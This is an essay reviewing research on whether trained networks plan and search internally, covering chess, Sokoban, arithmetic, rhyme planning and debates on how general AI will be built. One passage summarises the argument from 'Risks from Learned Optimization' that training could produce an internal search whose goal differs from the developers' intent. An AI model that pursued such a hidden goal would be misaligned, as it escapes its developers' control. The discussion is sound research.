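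Replacing every name with a random one reduced Gemini's total by 14 tasks but hurt weaker models far more. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, and DeepSeek R1 from 157 to 93. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but it never identified the other four domains. Its total fell by seven tasks in each group, so recognising a familiar domain can't be the main reason for its success with random names.

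The planners and language models used very different amounts of computation. Each planner had one processor core, 8 GiB of memory and up to 30 minutes per task, and typically needed only seconds for the tasks it solved. Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. Google has not published Gemini's size, but DeepSeek R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than planners. As a rough check, R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so 65,536 tokens would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, while a single core performs on the order of 10¹³ in half an hour. This comparison excludes the computation used for training, which is spread over every use of the model.

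We can't tell how the model solved the tasks from the number it solved. In Blocksworld, Gemini often wrote that it would put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works and requires no search, although the plan may be longer than necessary. A person who knows it can write a plan of hundreds of steps without considering alternatives. Other parts of Gemini's written reasoning used more general problem-solving techniques. The written reasoning also may not be a complete or accurate account of the computation that produced the answer.

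Failures are just as hard to interpret. In Miconic, the lift domain, carrying passengers one at a time always gives a valid plan. Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 tasks, while Gemini solved 36. A model might have learned that method and still make a mistake with a passenger in a long plan. If it wrote each step correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, it would complete a 1,000-step plan without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time.

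## Do trained networks search internally or apply rules of thumb?

A chess network that plays without an outside search program might compare possible moves within its layers, or it might respond to patterns that usually accompany good moves. Researchers can investigate which it does because they can read and change any number the network computes while it runs, but they also need to agree on what counts as search.

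### Two definitions of search

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) defined search as a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best one. His main examples were A* and gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. His example of something that doesn't search was a thermostat, which compares the room's temperature with a setting and reacts directly.

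John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different definition in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). A general-purpose search process accepts any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. The definition leaves open how the process finds the plan. People planning a trip to the grocery store, for example, rarely list complete plans and compare them. They notice that their calendar is tight, pick a free hour, and choose a store near where they will be.

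A* meets both definitions, since it compares candidate routes and works for any start and destination. Other methods meet only one. Deep Blue compared billions of positions before a move, so it clearly searched in Vendrov's sense, but its only possible goal was winning at chess. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard procedure for systems of linear equations, calculates the solution directly, without evaluating candidates. Vendrov thought it would be strange to call this search. It may still qualify under Wentworth's definition if all systems of linear equations count as a broad range of problems. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's essay, raised the same difficulty with a related method and preferred to reserve the word "search" for processes that evaluate proposals.

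Experiments on networks often test only whether a network contains a plan. This is a weaker test than looking for either kind of search, because the network may not have compared that plan with any other. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans or parts of plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best.

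### Does training favour search?

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training tends to produce compact solutions. They thought it might therefore produce a search procedure with a simple goal, which can be much more compact than a store of the correct response to every situation. They worried that this goal could differ from the one the developers wanted.

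Vendrov objected that a compact program can need a huge amount of computation. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Human programmers favour short programs to save their own time, but gradient descent works under different limits. Vendrov imagined a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answers within those limits. Computation used for search can't be used to improve the network's direct response, so the result might well be a loose collection of heuristics.

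He allowed some exceptions. Randomly generated mazes, for instance, have few patterns to exploit, so a network loses little by searching. Evolution may also have favoured compact solutions more strongly than gradient descent does, because its instructions had to fit into a genome.

Wentworth replied in August 2022 that efficient search relies on heuristics rather than trying out whole plans. A system can generate these heuristics itself by ignoring some of a problem's constraints, as domain-independent planners do. Heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time should begin most plans by finding a free slot, whether for a meeting, a workout or a holiday. Contraction hierarchies partly fit this pattern, since they work for any destination but only one cost function.

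Wentworth also defended the argument from compactness. If a solution needs only some of a network's weights, the rest can take any value, so more settings of the weights produce that solution and training is more likely to find one. He expected this to favour a few general components over many specialised ones. Search also creates subproblems of the same kind as the original. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program may first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a single procedure can find both only if it accepts different destinations.

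In a comment on the essay, Vendrov conceded that general-purpose ways of generating heuristics are a strong argument for expecting networks to learn something like A*, and said the essay had substantially changed his expectations. He accepted the argument about subproblems only for recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. A transformer instead passes information through a fixed series of layers once for each token.

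Vendrov still rejected the compactness argument. Training usually penalises large weights, and he saw no reason why a solution with small weights should have a short description. He added that if a network such as GPT-3 needed only a small part of its weights, people should be able to compress it to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In practice they managed about half before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a network with half its directions free would already be a strong case of the effect Wentworth described, and that the free directions might not match individual weights anyone could delete. Vendrov's evidence has also weakened since. In 2023 Meta's LLaMA outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks with 13 billion weights instead of 175 billion, although Meta trained it on more text.

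### How researchers look inside a network

A network's activations are the numbers its layers compute for a particular input. To find out what information they contain, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict some fact from them, such as a chess player's move after next. The probe may learn to work out the fact itself rather than read it from the activations, so researchers compare it with a probe given only the raw input or the activations of an untrained network.

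Even a good probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that information about the future may simply help with the current prediction. For instance, if a character has just bought a rope, that fact helps predict both the next sentence and a later climb, and a model can use it without having planned the climb. To test whether a network uses what a probe finds, researchers delete or replace activations and check whether the output changes as expected. As a control, they make similar changes elsewhere or in random directions.

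### Look-ahead in a chess network

Vendrov expected that the part of AlphaZero's network that suggests moves did not search, but he was unsure because it learns to imitate a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the corresponding network in Leela Chess Zero, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. This network keeps separate activations for each square of the board and reaches a Lichess rating of over 2,600 without any external search.

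The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, they made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's, to target more than simple pattern recognition. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations of one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. For the square where the third move lands, a replacement in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The average reduction was only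 0.55 for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination.

They also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting the one number that controls this link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

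This is strong evidence that Leela uses future moves to choose its present one, at least in hard tactical positions. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether Leela compares it with others. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, and reported evidence that it considers several lines. Both behaviors depended heavily on the position. Considering several lines is closer to search in Vendrov's sense, which also requires the network to evaluate the lines and pick the best.

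Look-ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela would choose if its later layers did nothing. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. The earlier experiments gave similar results on these "forgotten" puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

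Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with a quiet, safe move. Sandmann and colleagues therefore shifted the activations in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, a much larger gain than shifts in random directions produced. However, Leela now failed 129 puzzles it had solved before. Leela therefore contains both look-ahead and rules of thumb. Its preference for safety works well in most games but can override a checkmate the network has already found.

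### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play it using only rewards, with no model of how moves change the board. The network runs its three layers three times before each move. It solves more levels when given extra time at the start, which suggests that it plans but could have other causes.

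Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was improving a plan.

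The researchers then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They changed the network's activations to represent the long route. Changing the last layer's activations made the player take the long route and solve the level in 98.8 per cent of cases, and worked for the box in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 per cent of cases for the player and 4.1 per cent for the box.

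Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. The table gives each probe's F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100) and how often changing the corresponding activations altered the player's action as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
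| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was accurate fairly often, but the information it found had almost no effect on what the network did. Only the box directions had a large effect, and the researchers treated those as the plan. They found little evidence of search. They looked for activations that represented the value of each possible plan and found none, and the network did not need more thinking time on levels that took A* more work. They had low confidence in this conclusion.

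*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the network's weights, found something more like search. It identified parts of the network that each represent movement in one direction. The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets, then extends paths from them step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths leave the same square in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger one remains active. When the researchers cut the connections between two such paths, both remained active.

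The researchers also erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, which lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Because there were fewer of these other channels, the researchers ran a control in which they erased the same number of randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

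The Sokoban network generates alternatives, discards bad ones and chooses among the rest, so it comes close to search in Vendrov's sense. But it doesn't separately estimate how good each complete plan is. It tends to choose short routes because their two halves meet sooner. Sokoban also resembles the random mazes Vendrov named as an exception, so the result does not refute his view of networks in general.

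### Arithmetic and graphs

Algorithms and rules of thumb are easier to tell apart in addition, because the method children learn at school is short and works for numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models do not use such a method when they answer immediately. Instead, they use what the researchers call a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and promote certain answers. For 47 + 38, for example, one neuron might make answers from 80 to 89 more likely and another might do the same for answers that end in 5, and only 85 fits both. Interventions on these neurons gave causal evidence that they account for most of the models' accuracy.

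This counts against a strong version of the compactness argument, since training did not find the short general method. But small networks sometimes learn one. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on addition in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock face. It first memorised the examples and later learned a general procedure. The penalty on large weights was important to this change.

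Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, compared the two outcomes more systematically by training small transformers to find connections between vertices in graphs. With suitable training data, the networks learned to search. They computed the set of vertices reachable from each vertex, working on all vertices at once, and each layer enlarged these sets. If A's set contains B and C, and C's contains D and E, one layer can add D and E to A's set. The number of vertices a network can search this way grows exponentially with its number of layers. But the networks had more difficulty learning to search larger graphs, and neither adding weights nor having them write out their steps solved the problem.

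Training data can determine whether a network learns an algorithm or a rule of thumb. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which vertices are connected in graphs with a diameter of up to 3^L. The diameter is the largest number of edges on a shortest path between two connected vertices. When most training graphs were within this limit, the network learned the exact algorithm. Training on larger graphs instead led it to learn a rule of thumb based on how many edges each vertex has. Removing the graphs that exceeded the limit led both simplified and standard transformers to learn the algorithm.

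This supports Vendrov's point that a network's computing budget affects what it learns, but it also shows that gradient descent can find a general algorithm that fits the budget. High accuracy alone does not show whether a network has learned a general algorithm or a rule of thumb. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers were almost always right about connectivity in grids but failed to generalise on graphs made of separate chains. This is probably because vertices in a grid have something like coordinates, which a network can compare without following any path.

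### Planned rhymes

Large language models are harder to study because a single piece of text can involve many different computations. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because a poet who wants the second line to rhyme has to choose its last word early enough to lead up to it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku contained representations of possible rhyming words before it began the second line. When they suppressed the planned word and inserted another, the line's ending changed. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) explains that this intervention worked only at the line break, several tokens before the model wrote the word.

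Attempts to find similar planning in other models have had mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in all three families, and did so more reliably in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations, only Gemma-3-27B's rhymes changed much. The other models kept drawing on the earlier word they had to rhyme with, so the information at the line break had almost no effect. Probes alone would have suggested that all the models planned their rhymes.

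A model that has planned a word should also write a line that prepares for it. *What's the plan?* (2026) tests this by removing the last word of a line and having the model fill it in again. If the line was leading up to "trick", the model should choose it more often than it would after other lines. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, include this preparation in their definition of planning. They could change the rhymes of Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion weights, but found no strong evidence that the models shaped the earlier words to fit.

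The method of intervention can also affect the conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strongly they had altered the activations, and *Planning or Improvisation?* found that the best strength varied from 1 to 25 between setups. In one setup, inserting a different feature changed the measured effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline. A negative result may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong strength or feature.

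### Models that reason without words

Some newer language models apply the same layers repeatedly before producing a word, which makes them recurrent in the way Vendrov thought would favour search. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tests one such model, with 3.5 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured the probability of each answer after each repetition. The model usually spread its probability over several answers and then settled on one. In 32 per cent of cases it switched away from an early favourite, which improved accuracy by 34 per cent. When the researchers replaced the wrong answers with obviously unrelated ones, the model settled after 54 per cent less exploration. When they removed the correct answer, it never settled.

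The changes to the answers show that difficulty affects how long the model takes, but they do not show how it evaluates the options. The model also does not have to generate those options, because the question supplies them.

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) studies models that reason about graphs in this way. It compares their internal states with the sets of vertices that a search would reach after one step, two steps and so on, forwards from the start and backwards from the possible answers. The comparison can show that a model's states change in a pattern similar to a search, but this correlation does not show that the model uses those sets to reach its answer.

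### Has any network accepted a new goal?

Wentworth's definition depends mainly on whether a search accepts new goals. He thought a network that learned such a search might improve suddenly at many tasks, because it could apply the same procedure to all of them.

None of the experiments on Leela or the Sokoban networks showed a network pursuing a different goal. Changing Leela's activations made it play less cautiously, but it still played to win. Bush and colleagues changed the route by which the Sokoban network reached its goal, without changing the goal. The network can handle new positions for the boxes and targets. With modified weights, one version solved a level of 40 by 40 squares after training only on levels of 10 by 10. But nobody showed that it could do something else with the boxes, such as keep them away from the targets.

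Saparov and colleagues trained their networks specifically to look for connections between vertices in a graph. The networks can do this for different pairs of vertices, so they accept different goals within one kind of problem, much as A* does on a single type of graph. The rhyme experiments came closest to inserting a new goal directly, since Claude's line ended differently when researchers replaced the planned word. However, a rhyming word is a very simple goal, and the weak evidence of preparation in the Qwen3 models suggests that a new word does not always lead to a new plan.

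Language models, as whole systems, accept a wide range of goals. Gemini succeeded at planning tasks even when the names in them were random, which comes fairly close to meeting Wentworth's definition. But it relied on long written reasoning, and internally it may have one search procedure for every goal or many separate methods that each handle a few.

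## Will general AI be built from slow general search?

A language model that solves many kinds of planning task may use one search procedure or many separate methods. Forecasts about general AI divide in a similar way. Some researchers expect a few general methods to succeed with enough computation, while others think general AI will need a large stock of knowledge and specialised parts. An intermediate view is that a general learner will turn practice into fast skills and deliberate only about unfamiliar problems. Some researchers also think today's networks are the wrong basis for general AI.

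### General methods with more computation

Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have eventually beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He explained the pattern by the falling cost of computation. Adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program during a research project of a few years, when the available computation seems fixed, but it tends to make the program too complicated to take advantage of cheaper computation later.

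Sutton named search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computation. Learning can take a huge amount of computation during training and little afterwards, so his argument gives no reason to expect general AI to be slow in use. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled that researchers used to call both methods weak because they didn't use human knowledge, and said that the weak methods had "just totally won".

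Deep Blue is a poor example of such a win. Sutton attributed its victory over Kasparov to massive search, but Deep Blue also recognised about 8,000 chess patterns. The physicist Michael Nielsen describes one of them in a reply to Sutton's essay. A rook is stronger on an open file, a column of the board with no pawn in its way. If the pawn in the way might leave the file by capturing an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open file. Its designers considered this rule critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. Later programs fit Sutton's account better, since AlphaZero learned chess without human games and Stockfish's developers replaced their handwritten evaluation with a trained network.

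Nielsen also objects that "ultimately" in Sutton's claim gives no guidance about the next five or ten years. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, and a rough calculation supports him. Each of AlphaZero's 5,000 main training chips could perform up to 92 trillion simple operations per second, so nine hours of training took at most about 1.5 × 10²² operations. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed about a trillion per second and would have needed over 400 years to do that many. Even a thousandth of the training would have taken five months. Adding chess knowledge was therefore the right decision for a team that wanted to beat Kasparov in 1997.

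The example of speech recognition is also less clear than Sutton suggests. He writes that statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Harpy, the program that met the competition's targets, searched a single large network of possible sounds, but its designers had compiled that network from knowledge of grammar and pronunciation. Statistical training took over gradually in the following decades.

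The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people still supply the knowledge, but now build it into different parts of the process. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard type for recognising images. It applies the same small filters all over a picture because its designers know that an object can appear anywhere. People also choose and label the training images, design the training procedure and build specialised chips. Brooks wanted comparisons to count everything a method requires, including human ingenuity and energy. He noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

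Part of this reply is now less convincing. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained a transformer on images with very little built-in knowledge of their layout. After training on 1.3 million images it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks, but after 300 million it did slightly better. It learned from examples what Brooks thought it would be absurdly wasteful to make a network learn. But it needed far more data to do so, which supports his point about waste.

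Built-in knowledge also remains valuable in parts of science. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some particle physics problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become manageable when researchers build in the symmetries of the equations. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested in the same exchange that Sutton's lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

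Route planning looks like a counterexample to Sutton. A contraction hierarchy answers queries about 20,000 times as fast as Dijkstra's algorithm. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the same gain from hardware alone would take about 29 years. Nielsen makes a similar point about factoring large whole numbers, where better algorithms have helped far more than better hardware.

But computation has replaced some human knowledge in route planning too. Early route planners used mapmakers' classification of roads and ignored minor ones far from the start and destination, which could miss the best route. A contraction hierarchy instead calculates which junctions matter, though people invented the procedure and no trained network has made it obsolete. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton said he favours sophisticated algorithms as long as they scale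 with computation. More computation per query would do little for a route planner, because its answer is already optimal and arrives in under a millisecond. Sutton's lesson therefore better fits problems such as chess and language, where extra computation can keep improving the result.

Sutton doubts the common view that large language models are the lesson's greatest success. He told Patel that they use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In 2026 he called them both a positive and a negative example. This makes the lesson hard to test, because one could credit their success to scale and blame their failure on reliance on human knowledge. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

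### Knowledge and many special mechanisms

Edward Feigenbaum drew the opposite conclusion from earlier work. In 1965 he and his colleagues at Stanford began work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of a molecule from measurements of its fragments. The program could generate every possible arrangement of the atoms, but it became useful only when chemists supplied rules that excluded most of them. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's performance depends mainly on its specific knowledge and much less on its method of reasoning. He and Douglas Lenat later called this the knowledge principle.

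Expert systems built on this principle worked well in narrow fields. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, had several hundred rules for diagnosing infections. Under one rule, a rod-shaped organism that does not take up a certain stain and grows without oxygen is probably *Bacteroides*. In a test on ten patients with meningitis, eight specialists rated treatments without knowing who had proposed them. They accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations and at most 62.5 per cent of those from any single doctor in the comparison. *Power-Based Strategy*, a computer science course page, calls it surprising how well a thousand rules can work in a limited domain. It contrasts them with powerful theorem provers, which had failed to produce useful reasoning from general axioms.

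Expert systems were expensive to maintain. The computer manufacturer DEC used one called XCON to choose compatible parts for customers' orders. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and DEC had to change roughly half of them every year as its products changed. In 1984 Lenat tried to extend the approach to common sense by starting Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge by hand. He hoped that it would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. Cyc had tens of millions of rules and facts by the time he died in 2023, but it never learned from ordinary text on the scale he had hoped for. Language models later acquired much of the same knowledge by training on text, without hand-written rules. This is strong evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but much weaker evidence against the view that intelligence depends on having a lot of knowledge.

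Marvin Minsky put more emphasis on the variety of mechanisms. In *Problem Solving*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he pointed out that even a dozen blocks can be arranged in more ways than a child building a toy house could try in a lifetime. A program can do better if it can detect progress, although on a hard problem that may be almost as difficult as finding the solution. It can also split the problem into simpler ones. Already knowing the solution is the most efficient method because it avoids search entirely.

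In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small agents, none of them intelligent on its own. An agent for building towers, for example, calls on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. He thought that intelligence comes from the diversity of these agents and that no single principle explains it. The theory accounts well for people's many separate abilities, but it is difficult to test because Minsky rarely specifies an agent precisely enough to build. Nobody has produced general intelligence by assembling agents one by one.

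The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the same question in 2008, and their exchanges were later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a very rapid rise in one AI system's abilities. Hanson thought most ability comes from accumulated knowledge and many components, so no small team could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. He praised Cyc for taking knowledge seriously. Yudkowsky gave much more weight to architecture, the basic design of a mind, and pointed to the large difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees.

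Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero had strengthened his case. The program used one type of neural network and no human games, yet it reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. It played better than versions that had used centuries of human Go knowledge. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson's theory implied that a strong program would need many components from a wide market of suppliers, but AlphaGo Zero was simpler than its predecessors.

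Comparing three days with centuries is somewhat misleading, because AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day over 1,300 years. Hanson also thought that Yudkowsky had inferred too much from a single game, Go. He regarded AlphaGo Zero as one more simple tool with superhuman performance on a particular task, like the sorting algorithms computer science already had. He thought that broad abilities would still require complex combinations of tools, and that the best evidence would be how complex the most capable broad systems turned out to be.

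Language models have since provided some of that evidence. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 beat many specialised algorithms using a simple, standard transformer and a lot of computation. This supports Yudkowsky on architecture, since a transformer can be defined in a few hundred lines of code. But a trained model contains billions of parameters learned mostly from human writing, so unlike AlphaGo Zero, it depends heavily on accumulated human knowledge, as Hanson would expect.

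In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described how general ability could come from a collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Other services would develop AI by collecting data, proposing designs and testing them. When somebody needed a new ability, these services would build a system to provide it. The collection could then be general even if no single system in it was, and people would not need to build one agent with broad goals of its own.

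Drexler's proposal matches the way software companies work, and it explains why a general system need not store every skill in advance. The main objection is that separate services may not benefit from each other's training. One language model now translates, summarises and writes code, which used to require separate programs, and training on one of these tasks can help with another. Customers may also prefer a single agent that manages a whole project to a set of services they have to coordinate.

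### A general learner that acquires fast skills

The essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* frames the disagreement as whether general intelligence is compact, meaning that there are efficient algorithms that work across most real problems and are not made up of many narrow ones. The alternative is an ensemble, which combines narrow methods or generates them when needed. If intelligence is compact, improving at prediction in one field should reliably improve prediction in others, whereas an ensemble mostly has to learn each field separately. The essay infers that AI would progress more slowly if intelligence is an ensemble, since each improvement would have a limited effect.

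The essay cites the brain's specialisation as evidence for an ensemble. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer disorder has the opposite effect. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. As counterevidence, the essay notes that in people born blind, brain areas normally used for vision can take on other tasks, such as reading braille.

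These findings fit together if the brain learns in a fairly general way but produces specialised results. Babies get better at distinguishing human faces because they see so many, and braille readers use the same part of the brain for a different skill. The essay's definition of an ensemble includes systems that generate narrow methods as needed, so it could also describe this kind of learner. Separating how a system learns from what it has learned makes the distinction clearer.

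*A New Framework for Machine Intelligence* (Torres Montoya, 2018) defines general intelligence as the process that discovers and builds narrow, efficient solutions. On this view, a general system can beat a specialised one at its task only by creating a better specialised one. The paper's prototype compares Wikipedia articles, so it does not test the idea. Experiments on animals and people provide better evidence.

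In a common experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the researcher then makes that food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. When tested with no food delivered, a moderately trained rat presses the lever less, but a rat with much more training often keeps pressing. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained this by proposing that the brain has two ways to choose an action. One searches a tree of likely consequences, so it immediately accounts for the food's new value. The other stores a single value for each action, which is quick to use but changes only with further experience.

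In their model, whichever method is less uncertain controls the action. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, so it is more reliable at first. But searching a tree always involves some approximation, while stored values become more accurate with practice and eventually take over. The model also explains why rats that choose between two actions with different rewards can remain sensitive to a change in a reward's value after long training. The choice makes the task more complicated, so the stored values stay uncertain for longer.

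In 2011, Daw and colleagues asked people to choose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own pair of further options 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's pair 30 per cent of the time. Suppose someone chooses the first symbol, unexpectedly gets the second symbol's pair and wins money. A person relying on stored values would choose the first symbol again because a reward followed it, while a person who plans would switch to the second symbol because it is more likely to lead back to the successful pair. On average, people's choices showed the influence of both stored values and planning.

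The shift from planning to habit with practice is harder to show in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported such a change in 2009, but Sanne de Wit and colleagues failed to produce it in five experiments published in 2018. The habits people form over years may be difficult to create in a laboratory, or the change may be less common in people than in rats.

Experts still search. In 2023 Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied a game in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a search program to each player's moves by adjusting how deeply it looked ahead and how often it overlooked features of the board. The fitted programs also predicted how long players thought and where they looked. Stronger players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app, and they overlooked less. The researchers could only infer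 planning depth from a model, but several kinds of data agreed.

Skill may support deliberation as well as replace it. A player who recognises threats at a glance can use the time saved to look further ahead, much as AlphaZero's network makes its search more effective. Fast skills make each step of deliberation easier, and people may then deliberate more on difficult positions.

### Are current networks the wrong basis?

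Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks general AI will use them but will not come from scaling up language models. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet* (2026), he and Sutton are among a growing group of researchers who consider today's language models a dead end.

LeCun argues that if a model has a probability e of making a fatal mistake at each token, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with length. He also argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has received at least as much information through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text. His third objection is that a model which produces each token with a fixed amount of computation does not plan the way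 people do.

LeCun set out an alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His system would learn a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions while leaving out irrelevant detail. To plan, it would propose a series of actions, predict the results, score them and improve the series. It would then train a faster network to produce similar actions directly. The system would use slow search for unfamiliar situations and turn the results into fast skills, much like the general learner described above.

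The argument about errors has not held up well. It depends on mistakes being independent and never corrected. If a model makes a mistake on 0.1 per cent of steps, correcting nine out of ten mistakes raises its chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly from 37 to about 90 per cent. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored higher as its chains of reasoning grew longer, and in 2026 GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs of open problems in Lean, where one invalid step makes the whole proof fail. Reasoning models can also spend more tokens on harder problems, which answers part of the objection about fixed computation. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures on lift-planning tasks suggest that reliability over long plans is still a problem.

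Success at mathematics is much weaker evidence that a system will succeed in the physical world. A computer can easily check a proof and repeat an attempt thousands of times. The 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* points out that progress has been slower when models have to operate ordinary websites and applications, although success is often easy to check there too. One reason it gives is that a laboratory can't send a thousand copies of a model to practise the same purchase on a real shop's website. Developers have to build imitation sites, which takes a lot of work. This supports LeCun's and Sutton's concern with learning from the world, but it doesn't show that language models can't learn that way.

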